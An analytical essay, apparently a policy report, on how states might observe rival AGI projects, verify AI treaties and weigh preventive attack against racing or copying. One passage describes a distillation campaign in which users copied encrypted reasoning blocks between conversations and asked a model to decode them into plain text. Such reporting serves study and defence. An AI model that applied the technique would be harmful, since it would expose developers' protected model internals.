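Chips and buildings limit what a state can train, but they are little help in judging how close it is to AGI. From above, a site that runs chatbots for the public looks much like one that is training a new model. Outsiders may not even know who is using the site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the arrangement for a given site is sometimes secret.

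Spending is no better a guide. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 per cent of the country's output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They might spend that much because they expect AGI soon, or many more customers for their current models.

### Products, papers and people

A released model is much better evidence, because foreigners can test it. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, which they release with open weights. An American laboratory can download one, run any test it likes and see which hardware it suits. Zhipu's GLM-5, for example, released in February 2026, was compatible with Huawei chips. Chinese laboratories can learn less about most leading American models, because they can use them only through an interface the developer controls.

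Tests of a released model show only the minimum its developer is capable of, because the developer may have a better model in-house or may have weakened the one it released. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, announced that it had deliberately kept the offensive cyber skills of K3.1 Pro below what its training process could produce. The company did not want to release open weights that advanced the frontier of cyber capability, according to its statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter of October 2026. A government that tested K3.1 Pro to judge how well Chinese AI could help with cyber sabotage would therefore underestimate that ability.

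Governments can be slow to publish what they learn from open models. By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after finishing the technical work. Its officials may have seen the results sooner, but Congress and the public were judging the race on old information.

Papers reveal methods, and hiring reveals which problems a laboratory cares about, but neither shows whether the methods are working. A leak can show this directly, since an employee or a spy may have used the unreleased model. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system its staff use, through flaws in other companies' software. A foreign intelligence service that did the same could read researchers' messages about their latest results. But leaks are hard to check, and a laboratory that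 expects spies can plant false messages.

### What stays inside the laboratory

Outsiders have almost no way of observing a better algorithm. It may let a developer match a rival's performance with far fewer chips, but it changes nothing a satellite could photograph. The results of internal training runs are just as hard to observe, because a run that produces a remarkable model uses the same buildings and electricity as one that fails.

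A laboratory can also keep a model entirely for its own use. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Outsiders could judge that model's mathematics only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Another laboratory could use a similar model for months to improve its next one, without publishing anything or showing the model to customers. It would then be hiding its ability to automate research, which the Federation of American Scientists panel thought was a better guide to strategic risk than benchmark scores.

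A government can learn much more from a rival's internal results than from its construction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the government puts the chance that its rival is close to AGI at 0.3, and sees the rival finish another huge data centre. If 95 per cent of rivals close to AGI would build one, and 80 per cent of other rivals would too, the government should raise its estimate only to 0.34. If it instead obtains a test result that is ten times as likely if the rival is close to AGI as if it is not, it should raise its estimate to 0.81. In the worked example of preventive attack, the follower attacks if it knows where the project is and its estimate is above 0.4, so the test result would lead to an attack and the data centre would not.

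### Could a state hide an entire project?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the chance of detecting a covert AI project today. The available estimates concern how much computing power a state could hide, or how a covert project would fare under a treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to conceal it, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They treat the million or so untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

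Even that would be small compared with an open national effort. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents and use them for a 100-day training run. A hidden cluster of a million would need more than seven years to do the same computation, and one of 100,000 would need more than 70. A state that hides its project therefore makes much slower progress, unless it has much better algorithms than everyone else or AGI turns out to need far less computing power.

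Hiding 100,000 H100s would also mean hiding about 130 megawatts of electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce this much, so a state might generate the power secretly. A state could also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this feasible in principle, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Rivals would be most likely to notice during construction, by watching the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

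The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. The group estimated how many chips China could hide without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting them a year before the deal. It was 80 per cent confident that the answer lay between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group calculated that a project on the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The group gave such a project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win.

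A small share of the world's computing power can still be a large amount. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's follow-up article, a reader pointed out that its median estimate for the hidden project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group replied that this estimate didn't account for the chance of detection. The 1.5 million is a small share because the scenario assumes the world will have well over 100 million H100-equivalents by then.

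These figures are for a world with a treaty, inspectors and competent American officials, so they are too optimistic a guide to what the United States could detect now. The forecasters say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. They think secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal came late, when AI was already doing much of the research. One reader objected that China could gain from signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down.

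A state might instead split training between many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such a project would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. MIRI is promoting an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in showing that one could be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten also work for an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, yet they found that detecting hidden sites was the part of a treaty most likely to fail. Their more cautious conclusion is easier to trust, partly because it is less convenient for them.

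### The observability problem

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on each state noticing when a rival's project becomes threatening enough to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states are likely to misjudge this.

The MAIM proposal emphasises monitoring chips, computing power and data centres, but the article notes that progress can also come from new algorithms, model designs or better ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

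Progress might also come too suddenly for spies to detect it and leaders to respond. Spies would have to monitor many companies and sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy its work, so a state that catches foreign spies may treat them as part of an attempt to overtake it.

A state could then see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while its rival pulled ahead. In the attack condition, the state's estimate of p would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

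DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems. DeepSeek released the model's weights, so the surprise showed that Americans had misjudged how cheaply a follower could catch up, not that a follower could overtake the leader unseen. The argument from speed is stronger, but only if AGI arrives suddenly. Decentralising a project can help observers as well as the state hiding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that an extremely scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

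The two countries also differ in what they can learn about each other's AI work. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as lax and Chinese ones as much harder to infiltrate, while Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights. If that is right, Beijing has a fair chance of learning what American laboratories are doing before they release anything. Washington would learn a great deal about Chinese models, but mostly after their release.

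AI Frontiers argues that MAIM could still work if states tracked more indicators and agreed on clear thresholds for action. More indicators would help reduce the false alarms caused by chip purchases. But a threshold for AGI would have to depend on what a model can do, and outsiders can't measure that until they are allowed to use the model or the results are stolen.

### Verification and the dead zone

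Rivals could agree to let each other see more. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests infrared images, energy monitoring and customs data. Baker and colleagues add inspections of suspicious sites, cameras in data centres and checks of building plans for secret rooms that could hold undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 methods for enforcing limits on research as well as on chips. The methods that provide the most information about compliance also tend to expose the most secrets.

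| Method | What it could show | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large data centres, finished or under construction | Little that a rival could not already see |
| Sales, customs and supplier records | How many chips a state has and who bought them | The state's total computing power and its suppliers |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Weak points in the power supply |
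| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Undeclared rooms and missing chips | The layout and defences of the site |
| Monitors on chips, and repeating declared work | What kind of work the chips are doing | Training methods, and perhaps the model |
| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Secret projects of any size | Anything else the person knows |

Many proposed treaties rely on tracking chips because satellites can't find small sites. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose that governments monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary room.

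Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that K of the world's N chips are breaking the rules and that inspectors examine n chips at random. They miss all the offending chips with probability (1 − K/N)ⁿ, so a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one requires

n ≈ 2.3 × N/K

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes a world with 2.5 billion chips, in which a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. The paper estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear sites. With today's 20 million or so chips, the same formula gives only about 460 to 4,600 chips a year. But the formula assumes that inspectors can pick any chip in the world. They can't pick one in a building they don't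 know about, so random checks can't find hidden data centres, though they can police declared ones.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. If inspectors use AI to analyse what they collect, they will detect more cheating but also infer more secrets unrelated to the treaty. If the inspected state limits what they collect, some doubt will remain, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more access. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in earlier arms control, but it is harder to manage here because the inspectors' tools keep improving.

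Inspectors can enforce limits on a technology more easily if its military version looks different from its civilian one. Military and civilian versions of AI are often identical, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making AI's military uses easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards, such as watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay a premium for approved systems and exclude other suppliers from valuable markets. The collection's editors observe that this replaces a possibly unsolvable technical problem with a difficult political one.

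The cartel might stop a state from mistaking a civilian system for a weapon. It would help less in a race to AGI, because a model that a laboratory uses only to build its next model is neither a weapon nor a product. A rival could fear that model more than any military system, and it could not learn from the standards how good the model was.

### What laboratories disclose now

Laboratories currently announce a lot about their best models but control who can use them. In October 2026 Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index, two weeks after its previous flagship, Argon. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Google could use it yet. A rival government could learn from the announcement that Google had advanced greatly on these tests, but it could not check the claim or look for abilities the tests had missed.

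Competition for credit leads companies to publish other results. In the same month, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, which Claude had found, and dated the discovery to 16 October. OpenAI agreed to release its raw data so other scientists could check the result. Joliot wanted credit too, but physicists in 1939 had to reveal how they got their results, while an AI company can publish a proof without revealing how it trained the model that wrote it.

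A mathematical proof is unusually strong evidence of a model's ability, because experts can verify it without trusting the company. It is weaker evidence that the model is close to AGI, because a model that can settle an old conjecture may still be poor at running a laboratory or planning a military campaign. A company will also publish its successes and say less about its failures.

Chinese developers kept releasing open weights through 2026. The clearest recent limit on this openness is that Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's cyber skills, which the company presented as its own choice. It also said it planned to raise the cyber capability of its open models over time, so this was a delay rather than a turn towards secrecy.

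*Red Lines* recommended that the US Department of Energy test Chinese models in a classified programme, and that the Department of Commerce publish its own assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. If the US government followed both recommendations, it would become more open about how good Chinese models are and more secretive about the weaknesses it had found in them, which is also what a government preparing for sabotage would want.

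### Distillation and spying

A developer that distils a rival's model learns more if the answers it collects include the reasoning the model produced before replying. American companies therefore hide their models' reasoning.

OpenAI announced on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that it had stopped an attempt to extract this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains one of the methods. OpenAI sends the reasoning to the user's software as an encrypted block, and the software sends the block back with the next request. The campaign's operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked a model there to write it out in plain text. They did not have to break the encryption because the model could already read the block.

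The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests of this type. Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata* adds that OpenAI found related activity in a group of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the activity by 28 July. The company has not disclosed how many requests succeeded, and it is not sure that a single organisation was behind them all.

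Independent researchers have confirmed that the method could work. In early July they fed encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. After the researchers reported the problem to the companies, they could no longer repeat the attack.

There is much less evidence about who used the method. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. In September, Anthropic separately alleged that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and had also replayed encrypted reasoning. In July, before either company published its claims, Moonshot had denied that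 it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies have been distilling American models illicitly for almost two years. These claims come from companies and government agencies, not from court findings. Two competing companies describe similar behaviour, which makes it more likely to have happened, although both would gain from tighter restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

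Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is an optimistic forecast from a company that competes with the Chinese developers. But if distillation explains even part of their progress, a Chinese model's test scores partly reflect the ability of the American model it was distilled from. An American official who treats those scores as a measure of what China could build unaided will overestimate how close China is to AGI.

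A rival can't learn about a model through distillation if nobody outside the laboratory has access to it. The rival needs a spy or a hacker, and the intrusion into Anthropic's Slack suggests that an intruder could get in without attacking the laboratory's own systems. A state with such a source has to keep it secret, so it can't easily use what it learns to reassure a nervous public or to justify an attack to its allies.

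### What keeps laboratories open?

AI companies need money, and they get it by showing people what they have built. Customers pay for models they can use, and investors want evidence that a company is ahead. Chinese developers charge much less than American ones for access to their models, and open weights help them win users abroad. Researchers also want credit for their discoveries, and many would prefer to join the laboratory that seems to be winning.

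The law adds to this pressure when a company wants to sell shares to the public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document that American law requires. Mowshowitz learned from it how control of the company is structured and how its message to investors differs from its other public statements. A foreign government can read the same document. It would learn more about Anthropic's finances than about its models, but a sudden change in where the company's money comes from could show that it had found a more profitable use for its AI than selling it.

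This openness could end if companies could earn more by keeping a model to themselves, for example by using it to design much better models or to discover drugs they could patent. They already have a reason to hold models back, because competitors can improve their own models by distilling each release. The risk of misuse is another reason, as Moonshot's decision shows.

A government could also order secrecy. The Chinese government would find this easier than the US government would, because Chinese companies must assist the state whenever it asks. American companies have private shareholders and foreign customers who would notice if the products stopped improving.

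A state that wanted to hide its progress would do better to let its companies keep selling good models while reserving the best ones for itself, since an abrupt end to releases would look suspicious. A rival would find it hard to distinguish this secrecy from ordinary commercial delays.

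## Why would a state attack a rival's AI project instead of racing or waiting?

A government with good evidence that its rival is close to AGI could speed up its own project, wait and copy the result, look for a deal, or attack. The evidence on which it would choose comes from models, expert argument and crisis exercises.

Under the attack condition, a follower strikes when pqL exceeds c, where L is the loss if the rival succeeds and c is the cost of attacking. The earlier examples used invented values for L and c. A real government would have to estimate both, and experts disagree widely about them, especially L.

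### What would the follower lose?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the race could tempt states into preventive war. They assumed continued progress towards AGI so they could concentrate on the politics.

Their framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Clark (2025) quotes these from the version RAND later published, in issue 430 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A shift in power is frightening only if the state that gains is likely to use its new strength. Britain would fall far behind if American companies built AGI,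 but nobody expects it to sabotage American data centres.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

Explosive growth would let the leader outspend its rival on everything. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 per cent a year while the other grows 30 per cent, the faster one is more than three times as large after five years. Decisive weapons would matter sooner, since a state that could disable its rival's forces would not have to wait for its economy to grow. Speed matters because a follower with 20 years to adjust can find allies, copy the technology or bargain, while six months may be too short for any of these.

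The duration of the leader's advantage can matter as much as its size. Suppose the follower loses 10 for each year it stays behind, and values each year at 0.9 of the year before. If it never caught up, its total loss would be 100, as in most of the earlier examples. The table shows what happens with shorter gaps if an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working and the follower loses 20 by attacking, whether or not the attack works.

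| How long the leader's advantage lasts | L | The follower attacks when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19 | never |
| 5 years | 41 | 0.98 |
| 10 years | 65 | 0.61 |
| For ever | 100 | 0.4 |

In this example, a follower that expects to catch up within two years should not attack, even if it is certain that the leader is about to succeed.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence. That would mean the Communist Party losing power or China no longer being a great power. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States that kind of supremacy, and China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. The present American lead of six to nine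 months is therefore alarming mainly if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that the lead grows.

Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will greatly speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would be more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these experts' knowledge is mostly about AI, and the speed of growth also depends on how quickly factories, armies and ministries can use new ideas. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to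 make thousands of small decisions before they could use the drones.

AGI could also weaken the state that builds it. Stokes lists five ways it might change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects at home. Either of the last two could hurt the leader more than the follower. A follower that expected this would have less reason to attack.

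### What would an attack cost?

An attack would have to be very large to reliably stop a rival's project. Mazarr (2026) argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A smaller attack or a cyberattack would be less likely to lead to nuclear war, but also less likely to work. The attacker can therefore raise q only by accepting a higher c.

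Even a limited strike could grow into a wider war, because the victim would want to show that it retaliates against anyone who bombs its territory. The fighting might also begin elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, over which the United States and China might fight anyway. They think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Each government would then have little more to lose by attacking the other's data centres, since they would already be at war.

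War would also cut the attacker off from its rival's markets and suppliers, but this deters the two countries unequally. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, American and Chinese developers would both suffer, but China would lose less because American export controls already stop it from buying many of the best chips. The controls may keep the United States ahead, but by widening the gap they also give China more to fear from American success.

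A state can make its own AI projects less attractive to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres if AGI depends on enormous amounts of compute, so that an attacker can't stop the work by destroying a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy of resilience, in which the United States would protect its AI industry and prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. This would make American projects harder to attack. It would also give Washington less reason to attack China's, because a country that expects to survive its rival's success has less to lose by waiting.

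### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state without AGI?

Nuclear weapons make a country dangerous to attack, and they also limit what it can lose if a rival gets AGI first. In a chapter mainly about this limit, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, a state with AGI could become vastly richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to invade it safely.

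Fearon then considers how AGI might overcome this. If it could break into the networks that control nuclear weapons, the defender could disconnect those networks from all others. If AGI made a perfect missile defence possible, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A general can choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no machine could predict the result without information it doesn't have. A disarming first strike would also have to work the first time, with no realistic test, against an enemy that had prepared for it.

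He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he suspects that a country facing such a system would have even worse problems. He also accepts that if AGI seemed to threaten a state's nuclear forces, the state would build more of them, or new kinds, which would be dangerous and expensive. But he sees no case for attacking a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.

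Fearon's argument is stronger on invasion and national survival than on other losses, since a nuclear power that is safe from invasion could still lose markets, allies or a dispute over Taiwan. A government has reason to compete hard to prevent these losses, but it would have to care about them a great deal to risk a nuclear war.

Mueller's chapter in the same collection raises a different difficulty: leaders might not believe Fearon. Brundage agrees that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. But while every government knows what a nuclear weapon does, none has seen a weapon designed by AGI. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, which would make a preventive war less likely.

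Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because convincing leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare for it better but will also give them a stronger motive to attack a rival's project. Public statements can have the same effect on foreign leaders. When President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he gives Beijing a reason to fear an American victory.

### Which side is more likely to attack?

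Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

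The finding about monopoly suggests that once the leader has AGI, it may be more dangerous than the follower, whereas most discussion of preventive attack assumes that the follower would be the attacker.

The attack condition helps to show why a leader might attack when a follower would not. Before anyone has AGI, a follower would be risking war over a technology that might never work. Suppose it puts p at 0.5, q at 0.3, L at 100 and c at 40. The expected benefit of attacking is 15, which is less than c, so it holds back. A leader that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be able to use it to find and damage the follower's project. The leader would lose less from its rival's success than the follower would, because sharing the technology is better than being dominated by a rival that has it. But if p is 0.9, q is 0.6, L is 60 and c is 30, the expected benefit is about 32, which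 is more than c, so the leader attacks.

These numbers are based on the assumption that AGI lowers c and makes an attack more effective. If Fearon is right that the follower's nuclear weapons would still work, c might not fall at all. The leader could also use its AGI to stay ahead instead of trying to stop everyone else. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its nuclear monopoly, but it thought it had years to spare. A leader that knew its rival was a month away might act differently.

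If Burdette and Demelash are right, a follower has more reason for secrecy once the leader has AGI, because a follower that has nearly caught up then becomes a likely target. Such a follower has good reason to look further behind than it is. The leader will know this, so if a follower seems to be struggling, the leader may not believe it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a follower would start a preventive war. Cyber attacks might not work, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An invisible breakthrough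 might therefore be less likely to start a war than an obvious one. Secrecy is also dangerous, though, because a state that didn't know hackers had compromised its forces might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

All these judgements are about war. A deniable cyber attack is far less risky for the attacker, so a government that would never bomb a data centre might still try to corrupt the software inside it. Even if war is unlikely, sabotage, such as the mutual sabotage in Root's simplest game, could therefore be much more likely.

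### Following fast

A state that expects to lose the race could let the leader take the risks and suffer the consequences of any mistakes, then copy or steal the result. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Chinese developers already benefit from distilling American models, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

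This option belongs in the follower's calculation. Let s be the chance that copying or theft closes the gap in time, and k the cost of preparing for it. Attacking is better than following only if

p(q − s)L > c − k

Suppose again that L is 100, q is 0.5 and c is 20, and that k is 5. If theft has a 20 per cent chance of working, the follower should attack only when p exceeds 0.5, compared with 0.4 if theft were impossible. If theft has a 40 per cent chance, the follower should never attack.

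Following the leader and stealing its work has another advantage that the formula leaves out. A saboteur has to act before the leader succeeds, when it might still misjudge how close the leader is, while a thief can wait until there is something worth stealing. If the leader's project fails or turns out to be harmless, the thief has wasted some money but has not started a war.

A plan to steal the leader's model fails if the leader moves too fast. A stolen model is only as good as it was on the day of the theft, and a leader whose AI was rapidly improving itself might have a much better one within weeks. The follower also needs enough compute to run what it steals. Tighter security in American laboratories would protect the leader's investment by making theft harder, but it would also make sabotage relatively more attractive to a rival that had been counting on theft.

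Theft could also provoke an attack, even though it was meant to make one unnecessary. A hacker who can copy a model's weights may also be able to damage them, so a leader that discovers the intrusion can't be sure whether the intruder came to steal or to sabotage. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a leader with AGI is most likely to attack a follower that is about to catch up.

Following fast still looks better than attacking in most situations the United States and China are likely to face. The gap between them is short, copying has already worked to some extent, and a failed theft would have milder consequences than a failed air strike. The case for following weakens mainly if leaders expect one side to leap ahead suddenly and gain a permanent advantage.

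### What people choose in exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the American president during an imagined crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads them in discussing options that their staffs present. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

It has two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

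The participants often wanted to help American companies go faster. They proposed investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also had to decide whether to believe the Chinese programme's timetable and the American company's announcement, and they wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims itself.

How far they would go depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage took more seriously options that might help the United States but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI endangering humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with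 China.

These results fit Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about first-mover advantage drive the pressure to attack. They are weak evidence of what a government would do, because the participants did not face the consequences of their choices. They also show only how people reason on the American side, not how China would respond. But participants who received the same briefing reached very different conclusions, which suggests that a rival could not easily predict the American response even if it knew what the US government knew.

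Press coverage of Stokes's report in August 2026 highlighted a more dramatic response, the bombing of Chinese data centres. In the report, Stokes thinks Washington should consider extreme measures if China made a surprise breakthrough, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished building AGI. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and consider the consequences of the strikes.

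Stokes's recommendations are more cautious. He wants the government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and building a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and when frontier systems cross important thresholds. The exercise could just as well convince officials that bombing would fail. But Chinese planners who read about it may see less difference between studying an attack and preparing one.

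Iran has already bombed data centres in a different kind of war, hitting Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would bomb data centres in China or the United States.

### Can the leader promise not to abuse its lead?

A follower has less reason to attack if it believes that the leader will leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it will show restraint, meaning that it will choose not to threaten their survival even if it has the power to do so. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make a "decisive strategic advantage" possible, which they define as the ability to get one's way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. But they think other governments may fear it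 anyway.

This is Fearon's commitment problem again, but Patell and Guest look for ways to solve it. In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first gives up m to signal restraint. The follower then decides whether to attack, which would make each side lose c. If the follower waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive leader would gain V_D by exploiting that advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. If the leader did exploit it, the follower would lose V_B, which is larger than c.

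Friendly statements alone can't reassure a rival, because an aggressive leader will make them too, to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. Patell and Guest therefore compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey published rules | No |
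| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research | No |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies might punish it for breaking | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

An example with invented numbers shows why a leader can't prove its restraint through sunk costs. Suppose that exploiting its advantage later is worth 100 to an aggressive leader (V_D) and that a war would cost any leader 20 (c). The aggressive leader would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and exploit its advantage later, while a restrained leader would pay at most 20, since it would prefer war to paying more. An aggressive leader pretending to be restrained would therefore match any payment that a restrained one is willing to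 make.

A penalty of at least 100 for breaking the promise makes even an aggressive leader better off keeping its word, and an honest leader never incurs the penalty. The follower still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to, because either kind would keep the promise. The signal could reveal the leader's type only if an aggressive leader preferred fighting at once to holding an advantage it could not use.

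It is hard to find a penalty large enough to deter a state with AGI from breaking a promise. A state with overwhelming power might not care what its allies thought, and its voters might forgive a broken promise to an enemy. Sums of money that seem enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AGI had transformed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because governments and their aims change. If a restrained leader might become aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, the follower holds back only when

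p ≤ c/V_B

If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the follower can tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance that the leader turns hostile. This limit comes from the condition for an attack that is certain to work, with p now standing for the chance that the leader turns hostile. The calculation assumes that a hostile leader will exploit its advantage. A penalty larger than V_D would restrain even a hostile leader, so changing intentions matter most when the penalty is too small or the follower is relying on the leader's character.

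Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Losing them would be a large penalty for as long as they were useful, though an aggressive United States might try to take them back by force. The arrangement would also make the American project depend on a foreign government, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept it today.

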